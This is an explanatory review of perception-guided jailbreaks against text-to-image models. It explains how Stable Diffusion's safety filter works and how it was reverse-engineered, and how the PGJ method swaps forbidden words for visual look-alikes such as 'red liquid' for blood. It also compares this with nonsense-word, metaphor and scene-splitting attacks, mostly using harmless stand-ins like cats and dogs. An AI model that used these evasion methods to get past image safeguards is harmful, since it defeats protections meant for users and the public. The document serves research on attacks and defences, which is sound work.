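# Perception-guided jailbreaks against text-to-image models

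## How image generators turn prompts into pictures, and how they are filtered

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the best-known model that anyone can download, in August 2022. OpenAI's DALL·E and its successors in ChatGPT run only on servers that the company controls. These models can draw sexual, violent and otherwise harmful scenes, so their makers add safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

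A perception-guided jailbreak prompt describes something harmless that looks like something forbidden once the model draws it. The usual mild example is a red liquid that looks like blood. Whether such a prompt gets through depends on what each safeguard inspects, and therefore on the stage between prompt and finished picture at which it operates.

### From prompt to picture

Most published attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion because so many services run on it, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). When Stable Diffusion receives a prompt such as "a tabby cat asleep on a windowsill", a neural network called the text encoder first converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or a picture. Similar items get similar lists.

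The picture starts as random noise. During training, developers take real pictures with captions, add noise to each one in steps until nothing of the picture remains, and train a second network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption's embedding. Generation reverses this process. The network predicts the noise in a random starting pattern, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. The original method took about 1,000 steps, according to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024). Later versions skip many of these steps, which lowers quality somewhat.

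At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embedding and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, t)\,]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $c$ is the prompt's embedding, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1. A larger $\alpha$ makes the prompt influence the picture more strongly.

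Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Generation in the New Era*), and working on all of them would take too much computation. The model therefore works at an eighth of the height and width, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels.

Two features of this process help attackers. First, the word "cat" affects the picture only through its embedding, so any other text with a close enough embedding will also steer the noise towards a cat. Second, the starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a filter may block one picture but pass another.

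Many newer generators work differently inside. Wu and colleagues describe flow matching, which learns a straighter path from noise to picture and needs only a few steps. They also describe autoregressive models, which cut a picture into small units and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Hybrids use an autoregressive model to plan the picture and a diffusion or flow model to render it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the chat model itself. These changes matter less to someone who only types prompts and looks at the results than to someone whose attack depends on a copy of a particular text encoder.

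### CLIP and cosine similarity

Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that also has an encoder for pictures. Both encoders produce lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can compare a sentence directly with a photograph. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each round, they adjusted the encoders on a batch of 32,768 pairs to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the billion or so false pairings.

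The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with (4, 3, 0) for the text "a cat" and (3, 4, 0) for a picture of a cat. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A picture of a bus at (0, 3, 4) would have a similarity to the text of 9/25, or 0.36.

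Real similarity scores between a text and a picture are far lower than in this example, and they mean little without a threshold to compare them with. In Stable Diffusion's own filter, a score of about 0.2 is enough to count as a match.

### Where the safeguards sit

Attacks on filters are hard to illustrate, because a real example of a successful attack is a picture that few people want to print. In *SneakyPrompt*, which presents an early automated attack, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) used cats and dogs as stand-ins for forbidden content, to avoid material that they said might make readers uncomfortable. They rebuilt Stable Diffusion's filter to block both animals, placed it behind DALL·E 2 and printed the pictures of cats and dogs that got through. For the first version of the paper, they also had ChatGPT write 100 prompts about cats and dogs, and used a classifier for ten kinds of animal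 as one of the filters.

An experiment that uses cats as a stand-in for forbidden content tests the filter, but it gives little evidence on whether the generator could draw that content. Developers have no reason to keep cats out of a generator's training data, so the model behind the filter draws them readily.

Suppose a service bans cats and dogs, and a user submits the windowsill prompt. If the product has a chatbot in front of the image generator, the prompt reaches the chat model first. OpenAI (2025) said that in GPT-4o, the chat model can refuse to start the image generator because of its safety training.

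A prompt filter checks the text before any picture is generated. Yang and colleagues list three common designs: some filters look for banned words, some measure whether the prompt's embedding is close to that of a banned word, and some use a classifier to judge whether the prompt is acceptable. A word list that bans "cat" still lets through "a small furry animal that purrs", while an embedding check is more likely to stop both. All of these filters save compute, because the system doesn't generate an image for a blocked prompt, but none of them can take account of how the picture turns out.

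If the prompt passes, the generator itself may have a safeguard. One such safeguard is concept erasure, which trains a model to forget a concept or edits its parameters for the same purpose. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) lists methods that retrain part of the image network, most often the attention layers through which the prompt influences the picture. It also lists methods that rewrite those layers directly with a formula, and one that retrains the text encoder. A milder alternative leaves the parameters unchanged and steers each image away from unwanted content as it is generated.

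Erasure has a clear advantage over filters for open models, because anyone with the code and the weights (the model's learned parameters) can delete a filter and run the bare generator. An erased concept is gone from the weights themselves, at least to the extent that the erasure worked. A filter that catches the windowsill prompt returns a refusal, while a model with cats erased still returns a picture, perhaps of a windowsill with a cushion on it.

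The remaining checks run after the picture is generated and before the user gets it. An image filter examines only the picture, typically with a classifier trained on labelled examples of allowed and forbidden images, so clever wording in the prompt helps an attacker only if it changes the picture. A combined filter compares the picture with text, such as a list of forbidden concepts. Commercial services use several layers of checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, for example, describes refusals before generation and a monitor that checks both the inputs and the finished image.

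### Stable Diffusion's original filter

Stable Diffusion came with a combined filter and almost no documentation for it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out how the filter operates. Once the model has generated a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black rectangle.

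Three further embeddings, for "special care" concepts, make the filter stricter. When a picture comes close to any of these, all 17 thresholds drop. The code that Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reprints puts the drop at 0.01, so a threshold of 0.19 becomes 0.18. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has this adjustment the wrong way round, though their main text describes it correctly.)

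The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But the words were easy to recover because the encoder that produced the embeddings was public. The researchers ran it over long word lists, including the 10,000 most common English words, and looked for outputs that matched. The computation took about a minute on one graphics card and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. The researchers had close guesses for the other two, which they later corrected using a list found in an obscure public repository.

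All 17 concepts concern nudity and sex, and the three special ones concern children. None covers violence or gore, and in the researchers' trials violent pictures passed the filter without any attempt to evade it. This was probably the paper's most useful finding for developers who had built the model into an application and assumed that the "safety filter" covered such images.

Rando and colleagues also found a weakness in the comparison, which they named prompt dilution. Extra, unrelated detail in a prompt moves the picture's embedding away from the forbidden concept. In the toy example above, suppose the filter forbids "a cat", at (4, 3, 0), with a threshold of 0.9. It blocks the picture of the cat, which scores 0.96. If one picture shows both the cat and the bus, and its embedding is the sum of the two, (3, 7, 4), the similarity falls to 0.77 and the picture passes, although the cat is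 just as visible. Rando and colleagues suggested cutting each picture into its components and checking them one by one.

The filter also blocks harmless pictures. Boykis got a black rectangle instead of dolphins. Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Fifteen pictures is a small sample, but the difference is hard to explain by chance, and nothing in the policy could justify it. Closeness in CLIP's embedding space only roughly approximates perceptual similarity, which is how alike two things look to a person.

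### What makes a prompt a jailbreak

Yang and colleagues put the notion into a formal definition. Write $M$ for the text-to-image model and $M(p)$ for the picture it generates from a prompt $p$. Write $F(M, p) = 1$ when the filter blocks the request and $F(M, p) = 0$ when it lets the request pass. The target prompt $p_t$ is the openly forbidden request, and the attack prompt $p_a$ is the reworded one. Then $p_a$ is a jailbreak relative to $p_t$, which the filter blocks, if

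$$F(M, p_t) = 1, \quad F(M, p_a) = 0, \quad \text{and } M(p_a) \text{ has content similar to } M(p_t).$$

$F$ has to stand for the filter's verdict, which can be wrong. Yang and colleagues instead describe $F = 1$ as meaning that the picture has forbidden content. Taken literally, almost nothing would satisfy the definition, because two pictures with the same content would either both have forbidden content or both lack it.

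An attack prompt must pass the filter and still produce the banned content. If a service bans pictures of cats, the prompt "a teapot on a windowsill" passes the filter, but the attack fails because the picture has no cat. A prompt that would produce a cat also fails if the filter blocks it. Meeting both requirements is difficult because changes that help a prompt pass the filter also tend to make the picture less like the target.

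Checking the content is harder than the formula suggests, because the filter blocks $p_t$ and the attacker never sees $M(p_t)$ to compare with the new picture. In their first version, Yang and colleagues used CLIP to compare the new picture with the words of the target prompt, and accepted a similarity of 0.26 as close enough. The Stable Diffusion filter also uses CLIP, so their test of success shares CLIP's faults with the filter.

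Concept erasure doesn't fit the definition well, because it changes $M$ and leaves $F$ alone. An erased model with no filter lets every prompt through, so the only difficulty is getting the model to draw the cat again. It makes sense to compare such a model's output with what the generator would have drawn before the erasure.

How an attacker searches for $p_a$ depends on access. In a white-box attack, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would shift the output, and follow them towards a better prompt. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has this access. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what a user sees, either the returned picture or the refusal. Someone attacking a commercial service has only this access, and each query may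 also cost money, so Yang and colleagues assume a limited number of queries.

Black-box attackers can still run other models on their own computers. Yang and colleagues used a public CLIP text encoder as a stand-in for the one inside the target. Stable Diffusion uses that same encoder. DALL·E 2 had a different CLIP encoder that OpenAI kept private, so for that model the researchers had to assume that what works on one CLIP encoder also works on another.

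## Similar to look at, different in meaning: the idea behind the attack

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) turned the trick of asking for a red liquid instead of blood into a general rule for choosing substitutes. The attack takes its name from their paper, *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*.

### Two conditions on a substitute

Under the rule, a substitute should look like the forbidden thing but mean something else. Let $a$ be the forbidden word and $b$ the substitute. $P$ stands for how the thing looks to a person, and $S$ for what the phrase means. If the highest possible similarity is 1, then $b$ should satisfy

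$$\mathrm{Sim}(P(a), P(b)) \approx 1, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(S(a), S(b)) \ll 1.$$

"Blood" and "a red liquid" meet both conditions because they look alike but differ in meaning. "Blood" and a synonym for it would fail the condition on meaning. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a generated picture of a cup of something red, which could have come from any of three prompts, only one of which mentions blood.

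Each condition serves one half of the definition of a jailbreak. The difference in meaning helps the prompt get past the filter, and the similarity in looks keeps the picture close to the target. But the conditions apply only to the two phrases, while a jailbreak depends on the whole prompt and the resulting picture, so a substitute can meet both conditions and still fail. Suppose a service bans pictures of dogs. A Komondor is a sheepdog with a white coat that hangs in thick cords, and it looks a lot like a string mop when it lies down. The prompt "A large white mop on a porch" has little to do with dogs in meaning, and the resulting picture could pass for a sleeping Komondor or just look like a mop.

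The formula is inexact, since Huang and colleagues don't say how to compute $P$ or $S$ or give a number for "much less than 1". In practice, the similarity in meaning only has to fall below whatever threshold the filter uses. They rely on a language model for visual similarity, which has learned from text what colour and shape most things have.

The rule works best for concrete objects such as blood, which has a colour and a texture. Discrimination, which is also one of the paper's categories, has no characteristic look. Several of the paper's substitutions replace the name of an act with a milder word for much the same act. I would call these euphemisms, and they only weakly meet the condition that the substitute differ in meaning.

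The rule also doesn't help an attack get past an image filter that judges pictures as people do. Huang and colleagues targeted only prompt filters, which they considered more widely used and harder to get past.

### The trick before the formula

Huang and colleagues describe their method as the first jailbreak of its kind. It may well be the first automated one built on an explicit rule, but the trick itself is older. In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter issue on that model's 2022 launch, Fawzi described "visual synonyms" as one of the risks OpenAI had found. The model wouldn't draw a man with blood on his shirt, but it would draw him with a harmless red stain that most people would take for blood.

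A year later, Yang and colleagues raised the same problem as a limit on concept removal. They argued that even if developers tried to prevent forbidden pictures by keeping a concept out of the model altogether, for example by censoring its training data, a person could still describe the concept in other words, such as "red liquid" for "blood".

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove pictures of graphic violence and sexual content from the dataset, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. But a model can learn to draw a stained shirt from pictures of shirts and pictures of red liquids, and no developer would delete those. OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that early versions of DALL·E 3 were still prone to visual synonyms. It called them a weakness of classifiers that check the prompt, and a reason to use several layers of safeguards.

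Automated systems can learn this kind of substitution from very few examples. *ART* (2024) describes a language model trained to write harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures, so that developers can find such prompts before users do. The model learned to use a red liquid as a stand-in for blood, although only five of its 8,183 training prompts did so.

### What changes when the output is a picture

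A prompt for a picture doesn't need to contain the forbidden meaning. Someone who asks for a shirt with a red liquid on it gets exactly that, and people who see the picture take the liquid for blood. In an attack on a chatbot, the harm is in the words the chatbot returns. The user can hide the forbidden question in a story or a code, but it has to be somewhere in the prompt, or the answer will be about something else.

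Attacks on text classifiers have a longer history, and Yang and colleagues considered whether they would work on image generators. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. BAE blanks out part of a sentence and has a language model fill the gap. TextBugger swaps, removes or substitutes the words that most affect the classifier's output. Other attacks change a word's spelling but keep it looking almost the same, as in "n1ce" for "nice". All of them try to change the classifier's output without changing how a human reader understands the sentence.

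These methods were designed for tasks that involve no pictures, so none of them checks the picture a prompt produces. Suppose a user writes "d0g" to get past a ban on dogs. A person reads it as "dog", and a simple word list misses it. But the generator's text encoder splits "d0g" into different pieces from "dog" and may give it a very different embedding, so the dog can vanish from the picture. Yang and colleagues found that content was lost in this way when they ran the three methods against Stable Diffusion's filter. The perception-guided attack also uses a different kind of resemblance, since a mop looks like a dog as an object, while "d0g" looks like "dog" as written text.

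### Synonyms, nonsense words, metaphors and split scenes

Several other ways of rewording a prompt resemble the look-alike, and the literature sometimes groups them together, but the two conditions separate them fairly well. The examples below assume a filter that bans dogs.

| Technique | Example | Does it look like a dog? | Does it mean something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | "a large white mop" | It can | Yes |
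| Synonym | "a hound" | Yes | No |
| Nonsense word | An invented string of letters | Only if the generator happens to draw a dog | It means nothing to a reader |
| Metaphor | "a furry burglar alarm" | Only if the generator resolves the metaphor | Literally yes, but not as intended |
| Split scene | Nose, tail and paws in separate sentences | Yes, once the parts come together | Each part does, the whole doesn't |
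| Implicit prompt | "a park on a Sunday morning" | Yes, if a dog turns up | Usually |

Synonyms are the easy case, because a filter that compares embeddings should catch them.

Yang and colleagues' own attack tries nonsense words until one passes the filter and the picture still matches the target. Such a word means nothing to a person, so it can't resemble anything, but its embedding may still be close to that of "dog". The attack therefore exploits a difference between how people and encoders process text. Nonsense words are also conspicuous, so a filter could reject any word that isn't in a dictionary, as Yang and colleagues pointed out, but this wouldn't block a real word such as "mop".

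Metaphors fit this idea less clearly. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its approach from the party game Taboo, in which one player describes a thing without naming it and another guesses what it is. Its harmless example is an airplane described as "a flying steel giant that carries many people". Taken literally, a steel giant doesn't look much like an airplane, so the phrase doesn't meet the condition that the two look alike. It works only if the generator, in the role of the second player, interprets the phrase as an airplane.

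In their system, one language model generates a metaphor, a second adds a setting that makes the metaphor easier to interpret, and a third writes the prompt. Another program learns from a few trial queries which candidate prompt is most likely to succeed and tries that one next. The setting mattered more than the metaphor. According to a model that evaluates the pictures, 66% of attacks succeeded with neither, 71% with the metaphor alone, 78% with the setting alone and 81% with both.

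Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported that their metaphor attack succeeded against DALL·E 3 on 78% of a small sample of 40 target prompts, ten from each of four categories. The look-alike method of Huang and colleagues succeeded on 45% of the same sample. The comparison isn't quite even, because the metaphor attack used about seven queries per success and could use their results, while the look-alike method makes its substitution without querying the generator.

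The guessing also makes the results erratic. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the same sexual-content prompts with different starting noise, only some of the pictures contained nudity. Violence prompts they developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 93% of the time on that model and 89% on FLUX, a newer one. For sexual content, the rate fell from 75% to 43%. The team attributes such drops to differences in how well models infer what a metaphor implies. Differences in what the models can draw could also explain them, and I don't see how the data would separate the two explanations.

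DACA, an attack that Deng and Chen published in 2023, works by splitting up a scene. According to Huang and colleagues, it breaks a forbidden prompt into harmless descriptions of the picture's individual elements and also substitutes words within each description. A user facing the ban on dogs might describe a wet nose in one sentence, a wagging tail in the next and a collar in a third. None of these sentences is about a dog, but anyone who reads all three knows that the picture will show one. Each sentence therefore meets the condition on meaning, but the prompt as a whole does not. Splitting also makes prompts long. Huang and colleagues found that some DACA prompts exceeded 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for two of the six generators they tested.

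"Implicit prompt" is a broader term for any prompt that reads as harmless but yields a harmful picture, for whatever reason. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) collected such prompts through a public contest. Participants typed a prompt, received up to 12 pictures from several models, and picked out a harmful one. They then named their strategy and rewrote the prompt to describe the harmful picture openly, in effect working backwards from the attack prompt to the target prompt. The strategies on the form included visual synonyms, coded language, and combinations of concepts that are safe separately but not together.

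People sometimes write implicit prompts without meaning to produce anything unsafe. *DataPerf* (2022), describing the same contest, separates these benign prompts from "subversive" ones meant to get past a filter. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally returned suggestive pictures in response to innocent requests, including one for a picnic in the park. It also used the user's intent to distinguish these requests from visual synonyms. But a filter can check only the words, and the same request for a red liquid can come from an attacker or from someone designing a drinks menu.

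### Why banning the substitutes doesn't work

Huang and colleagues argue that word lists can't stop their attack. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A word list blocks a prompt only if the prompt contains a listed word or, in more flexible versions, a phrase close in meaning to one.
2. A good substitute is not on the list, and it isn't close in meaning to anything on the list.
3. To stop the substitute, the service therefore has to add it.
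4. The substitute is an ordinary phrase that most people use for ordinary reasons.
5. So adding it blocks ordinary requests.

The second premise restates the condition on meaning. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and the evidence for it is good. Huang and colleagues point out that banning their substitute for blood would also block a picture of a man having a drink on a beach. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for safety tests, lists the top 20 unsafe keywords for each kind of risky prompt. The lists include "clown", "smoke" and "dirt", and "red liquid" itself appears under bloody content. A filter built from these lists would block harmless prompts, such as those for a circus clown or smoke from a campfire.

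The number of substitutes makes the attack even harder to block. Quaye and colleagues report at least ten substitutes for blood from their contest. Banning one of them inconveniences a service's honest users and still leaves attackers at least nine others.

However, some services would lose more than others by banning such phrases. A drawing app for small children could ban all mention of red liquids and lose very little. The argument also applies only to lists of single words and phrases. A rule could instead allow "red liquid" in general but block it when the prompt also mentions a knife.

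### Judging the whole sentence

That kind of rule invites the objection that a language model can judge the whole prompt, and the rest of the prompt often reveals what the substitute stands for. A red liquid in a glass is a drink, so for the picture to look violent, the prompt has to put the liquid somewhere that suggests an injury. A careful reader would use that placement to infer the intent. Similarly, putting the mop in a basket with a bone makes it look more like a dog, but also makes it easier to guess what the user wants.

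Huang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to check 1,000 openly forbidden prompts and the rewritten version of each. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewrites. This is a success for the attack, as they say, but GPT-4o still caught more than half of the rewrites, far more than a word list should catch by their own argument. Some of the rewrites it passed may have been harmless, because the test didn't involve the pictures. Huang and colleagues also gave no rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts, so it is unclear how much such a filter would inconvenience users.

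Language models seem to give less decisive estimates when a prompt is metaphorical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had four models estimate the probability that a prompt was sexual, using 100 openly sexual prompts, 100 safe versions of the same prompts and 100 metaphorical ones. Estimates were close to 1 for the sexual prompts, close to 0 for the safe ones and mostly between 0.2 and 0.7 for the metaphorical ones. The researchers interpret this as a failure of detection. But if safe prompts score near 0, a service could stop most of the metaphorical prompts by blocking everything above 0.2. The safe prompts, though, were plain descriptions with the sexual content removed. A fair test would include innocent metaphors, because a threshold of 0.2 might also block harmless poetry.

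People also find prompts harder to judge than pictures. Quaye and colleagues hired 14 professional raters and mixed in items with known answers to check their work. On average, the raters were 92% accurate in judging whether a picture was safe and 82% accurate for prompts.

Even a text filter that understood every prompt perfectly would have to predict what the picture will show. OpenAI had this problem when it trained an image classifier for DALL·E 3. To save labour, it first labelled each training picture safe or unsafe based on how a text filter had rated its prompt. Many labels were wrong, because prompts that the filter had flagged could still produce harmless pictures. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that examines the pictures. On one test set, the classifier's chance of scoring a random unsafe picture above a random safe one rose from about 74% to 81%.

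### Are looks and meaning separate in CLIP?

The two conditions treat visual similarity and similarity in meaning as separate. This is a reasonable simplification for a filter that learned from text alone, but it is more doubtful for one that uses CLIP, whose text encoder learned by matching captions to pictures. If captions about blood and captions about red paint come with similar pictures, training pulls the embeddings of both captions towards those pictures, and so towards each other. The filter's measure of meaning would then partly reflect visual similarity, and an attacker would struggle to find a phrase that looks similar when drawn but measures as different in meaning.

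But training also pushes texts apart. Pictures of blood tend to show injuries, and pictures of paint tend to show walls and brushes, so an encoder scores better if it keeps the two captions distinct. A toy example shows how the effects combine. Suppose the three numbers in an embedding measure redness, injury and decorating, with "blood" at (3, 4, 0) and "red paint" at (3, 0, 4). The redness is identical, but the cosine similarity is only 9/25, or 0.36. Putting the paint in an accident scene makes the picture convincing, but it also adds (0, 4, 0) to the embedding. The prompt is then at (3, 4, 4), and its similarity to the banned word "blood" rises to 0.78.

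Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such tidy labels, and Huang and colleagues don't report how close their substitutes come to the originals in CLIP. The nearest evidence comes from a different team's paper, *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which followed the generation process inside Stable Diffusion for three kinds of prompt: openly violent ones, look-alikes such as spilled red paint, and harmless controls such as spilled blue paint. The unfinished pictures for the look-alikes resembled those for the controls in the early steps, but moved towards those for the violent prompts in the late steps. Much of this shift came from a small number of the network's attention heads, units that carry information from the prompt and between parts of the picture. The same heads were also active for openly violent prompts.

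This suggests that much of the resemblance emerges while the model generates the image, which also explains why developers have trouble removing it. Suppressing concepts inside the generator runs into the same problem as word lists. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that methods that suppress a concept by name miss its look-alikes, while broader suppression spoils harmless pictures with the same colours and textures.

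Still, the prompt reaches the image network only through its embedding, so the embedding must contain whatever makes the picture look like blood. Cosine similarity reduces two embeddings, each a long list of numbers, to a single number, while the image network uses the full list for each prompt. Two prompts can therefore have low cosine similarity and still produce pictures that a person can't tell apart.

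## Predicting what a picture will look like without generating it

A person can find a harmless substitute for a forbidden word by picturing the forbidden thing and thinking of something that looks like it. Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ), a method by Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to do this, relying on the model's knowledge of colour and shape. PGJ turns a target prompt into an attack prompt by replacing the words most likely to trigger a filter, without querying the image model.

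### Two stages and no pictures

In the first stage, the language model identifies the unsafe words in the target prompt. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-4 for this because its safety training had already taught it to recognise such content. In the second stage, the language model replaces each unsafe word with a phrase that means something else but would look similar in a picture, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, if a service banned images of dogs, the model could replace "a dog" in "A dog asleep on a porch" with "a large white mop".

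In the second stage, the language model at first took visual similarity to mean similar spelling, as if it had offered "fog" for "dog". Such a prompt would pass the filter but produce a picture of fog. Huang and colleagues had to specify that the things themselves should look alike.

Despite the name, nothing in PGJ looks at a picture. If $R$ stands for the language model's rewriting, the whole method is

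$$p_a = R(p_t).$$

The image model $M$ doesn't appear in this formula, so PGJ writes the same prompt for every generator and doesn't check whether the mop in the picture looks like a dog. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, correctly describes the method as needing no knowledge of a specific model. Mou, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *CollageAttack* that PGJ's phrases keep "similar human-perceived meanings", which could wrongly suggest that someone measured what people perceive. Huang and colleagues collected no perceptual ratings, and their rule requires each phrase to differ in meaning from the words it replaces.

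An attacker benefits from predicting the picture without querying the target model. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that attacks which repeatedly query the target are costly and exposed to monitoring. PGJ sends the service only one ordinary-looking prompt, but this means it can't correct a wrong guess about the picture.

### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 target prompts, 200 each for discrimination, illegal activity, sexual content, invasion of privacy and violence. They tested five commercial services (OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, Alibaba's Tongyiwanxiang, Tencent's Hunyuan, and CogView3) and one open model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The models date from 2022 to 2024. The paper first appeared in August 2024, then in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025.

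The comparison of PGJ with four earlier attacks used a smaller set of 100 prompts because some of those attacks are slow. SneakyPrompt searches for nonsense words, and DACA splits up the scene. MMA-Diffusion uses gradients from a copy of a text encoder to find strings that the encoder treats like the forbidden prompt, and Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts from an extracted representation of the forbidden concept. The attack success rate here is the share of attack prompts that got past the safety check, a looser standard than most later papers use.

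| Attack | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 | Tongyi­wanxiang | SDXL | Hunyuan | CogView3 | Average | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.915 | 5.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,810 |
| DACA | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 65 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 426 |
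| SneakyPrompt | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 278 |

PGJ has the highest average, but its lead over DACA comes entirely from DALL·E 2 and Hunyuan, the two models for which DACA's prompts were often too long. On the other four models, DACA averaged 0.91 and PGJ 0.90. An attacker who shortened DACA's prompts might do about as well as PGJ, though the shorter prompts could be less effective.

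The difference in speed is more convincing. PGJ needed 5.5 seconds to write a prompt, while MMA-Diffusion needed half an hour. PGJ is faster because it only queries a language model, whereas MMA-Diffusion optimises its strings step by step and SneakyPrompt waits for responses from an image model.

PGJ's prompts also read like normal English. Huang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. PGJ's prompts scored about 185, against 882 for SneakyPrompt, about 6,500 for MMA-Diffusion and 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell. A filter that rejects gibberish would stop many prompts from the other three attacks but few from PGJ. DACA scored lower still, at 36, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the length of its prompts.

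On the full set of 1,000 prompts, PGJ succeeded at least 90% of the time in nearly every category on every model. The clear exceptions were sexual content on both OpenAI models (57% on DALL·E 2 and 60.5% on DALL·E 3) and violence on DALL·E 3 (78%). Huang and colleagues found that sexual content was also the hardest category for the other attacks.

PGJ's average success rate on DALL·E 3 across the five categories was 0.84 with 1,000 prompts, but only 0.72 with the 100 prompts used in the comparison. The gap is too large to be due to chance if the 100 were a random sample from each category, and Huang and colleagues don't explain it. OpenAI could have changed the service between the two runs, or the smaller set could have contained harder prompts, and either would make the 0.72 figure less precise than it looks.

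### A trade-off between rewriters

Huang and colleagues also swapped the language model that does the rewriting and tested the results on DALL·E 3. They conclude that PGJ works about equally well with all three models they tried. The numbers for the two hardest categories suggest something more interesting:

| Rewriter | Sexual content: success | Sexual content: similarity | Violence: success | Violence: similarity |
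|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.485 | 0.375 | 0.645 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4o | 0.605 | 0.352 | 0.780 | 0.371 |
| Tongyiqianwen | 0.795 | 0.335 | 0.855 | 0.330 |

Similarity here measures how well the picture matches the target prompt, as scored by BLIP, another model that relates pictures to text. In both categories, the rewriters that got more prompts past the filter also produced pictures further from the target. Tongyiqianwen, Alibaba's language model, may have chosen tamer phrases. Three rewriters are too few to establish a pattern, and the differences in similarity are small. But this result would be expected if some of the extra successes were prompts that had lost part of their forbidden content, which can't be detected from a success rate that counts only prompts past the filter.

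### What the SDXL column measures

Every attack in the comparison scored 1.00 on SDXL, including the ones that did badly elsewhere. The most likely reason is that SDXL had no filter to refuse prompts, so any attack would have scored 1.00. SDXL is an open model that people run on their own computers, and Huang and colleagues mention no filter in front of it. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, note that researchers usually train automated attackers on SDXL or a similar local model without any outside filter.

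An attacker wouldn't need PGJ in that case anyway, because SDXL readily draws much of what an attack is meant to produce. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gave it openly risky prompts, and it drew a risky picture for 82% of them in at least one of two tries. That figure is higher than it would be for arbitrary prompts, because the benchmark had kept only prompts that worked on two other generators.

Leaving SDXL out lowers PGJ's average only from 0.915 to 0.898, and PGJ stays in first place. The larger problem is that the comparison has no row for unaltered prompts on any of the six models. A jailbreak has to start from a prompt that the filter blocks, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,000 prompts the commercial services blocked. Many of the prompts concern discrimination or privacy, and a filter built mainly to catch nudity and gore might have let them through unaltered, in which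 case PGJ would get credit for prompts that didn't need a jailbreak.

### Prompt filters only

PGJ is not designed to get past an image filter. Huang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to be, because its prompts succeeded on commercial services that may also check pictures. This argument is weak because they did not confirm that the pictures were harmful. For example, a picture of an actual mop would get past an image filter that bans dogs, and their measure would count the prompt for it as a success.

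When GPT-4o served as the prompt filter, it caught more than half of PGJ's prompts. It had probably written those prompts itself, because its scores in the comparison of rewriters exactly match the main results on DALL·E 3, which suggests it was the default rewriter. If so, GPT-4o was good at spotting its own disguised prompts without seeing the originals.

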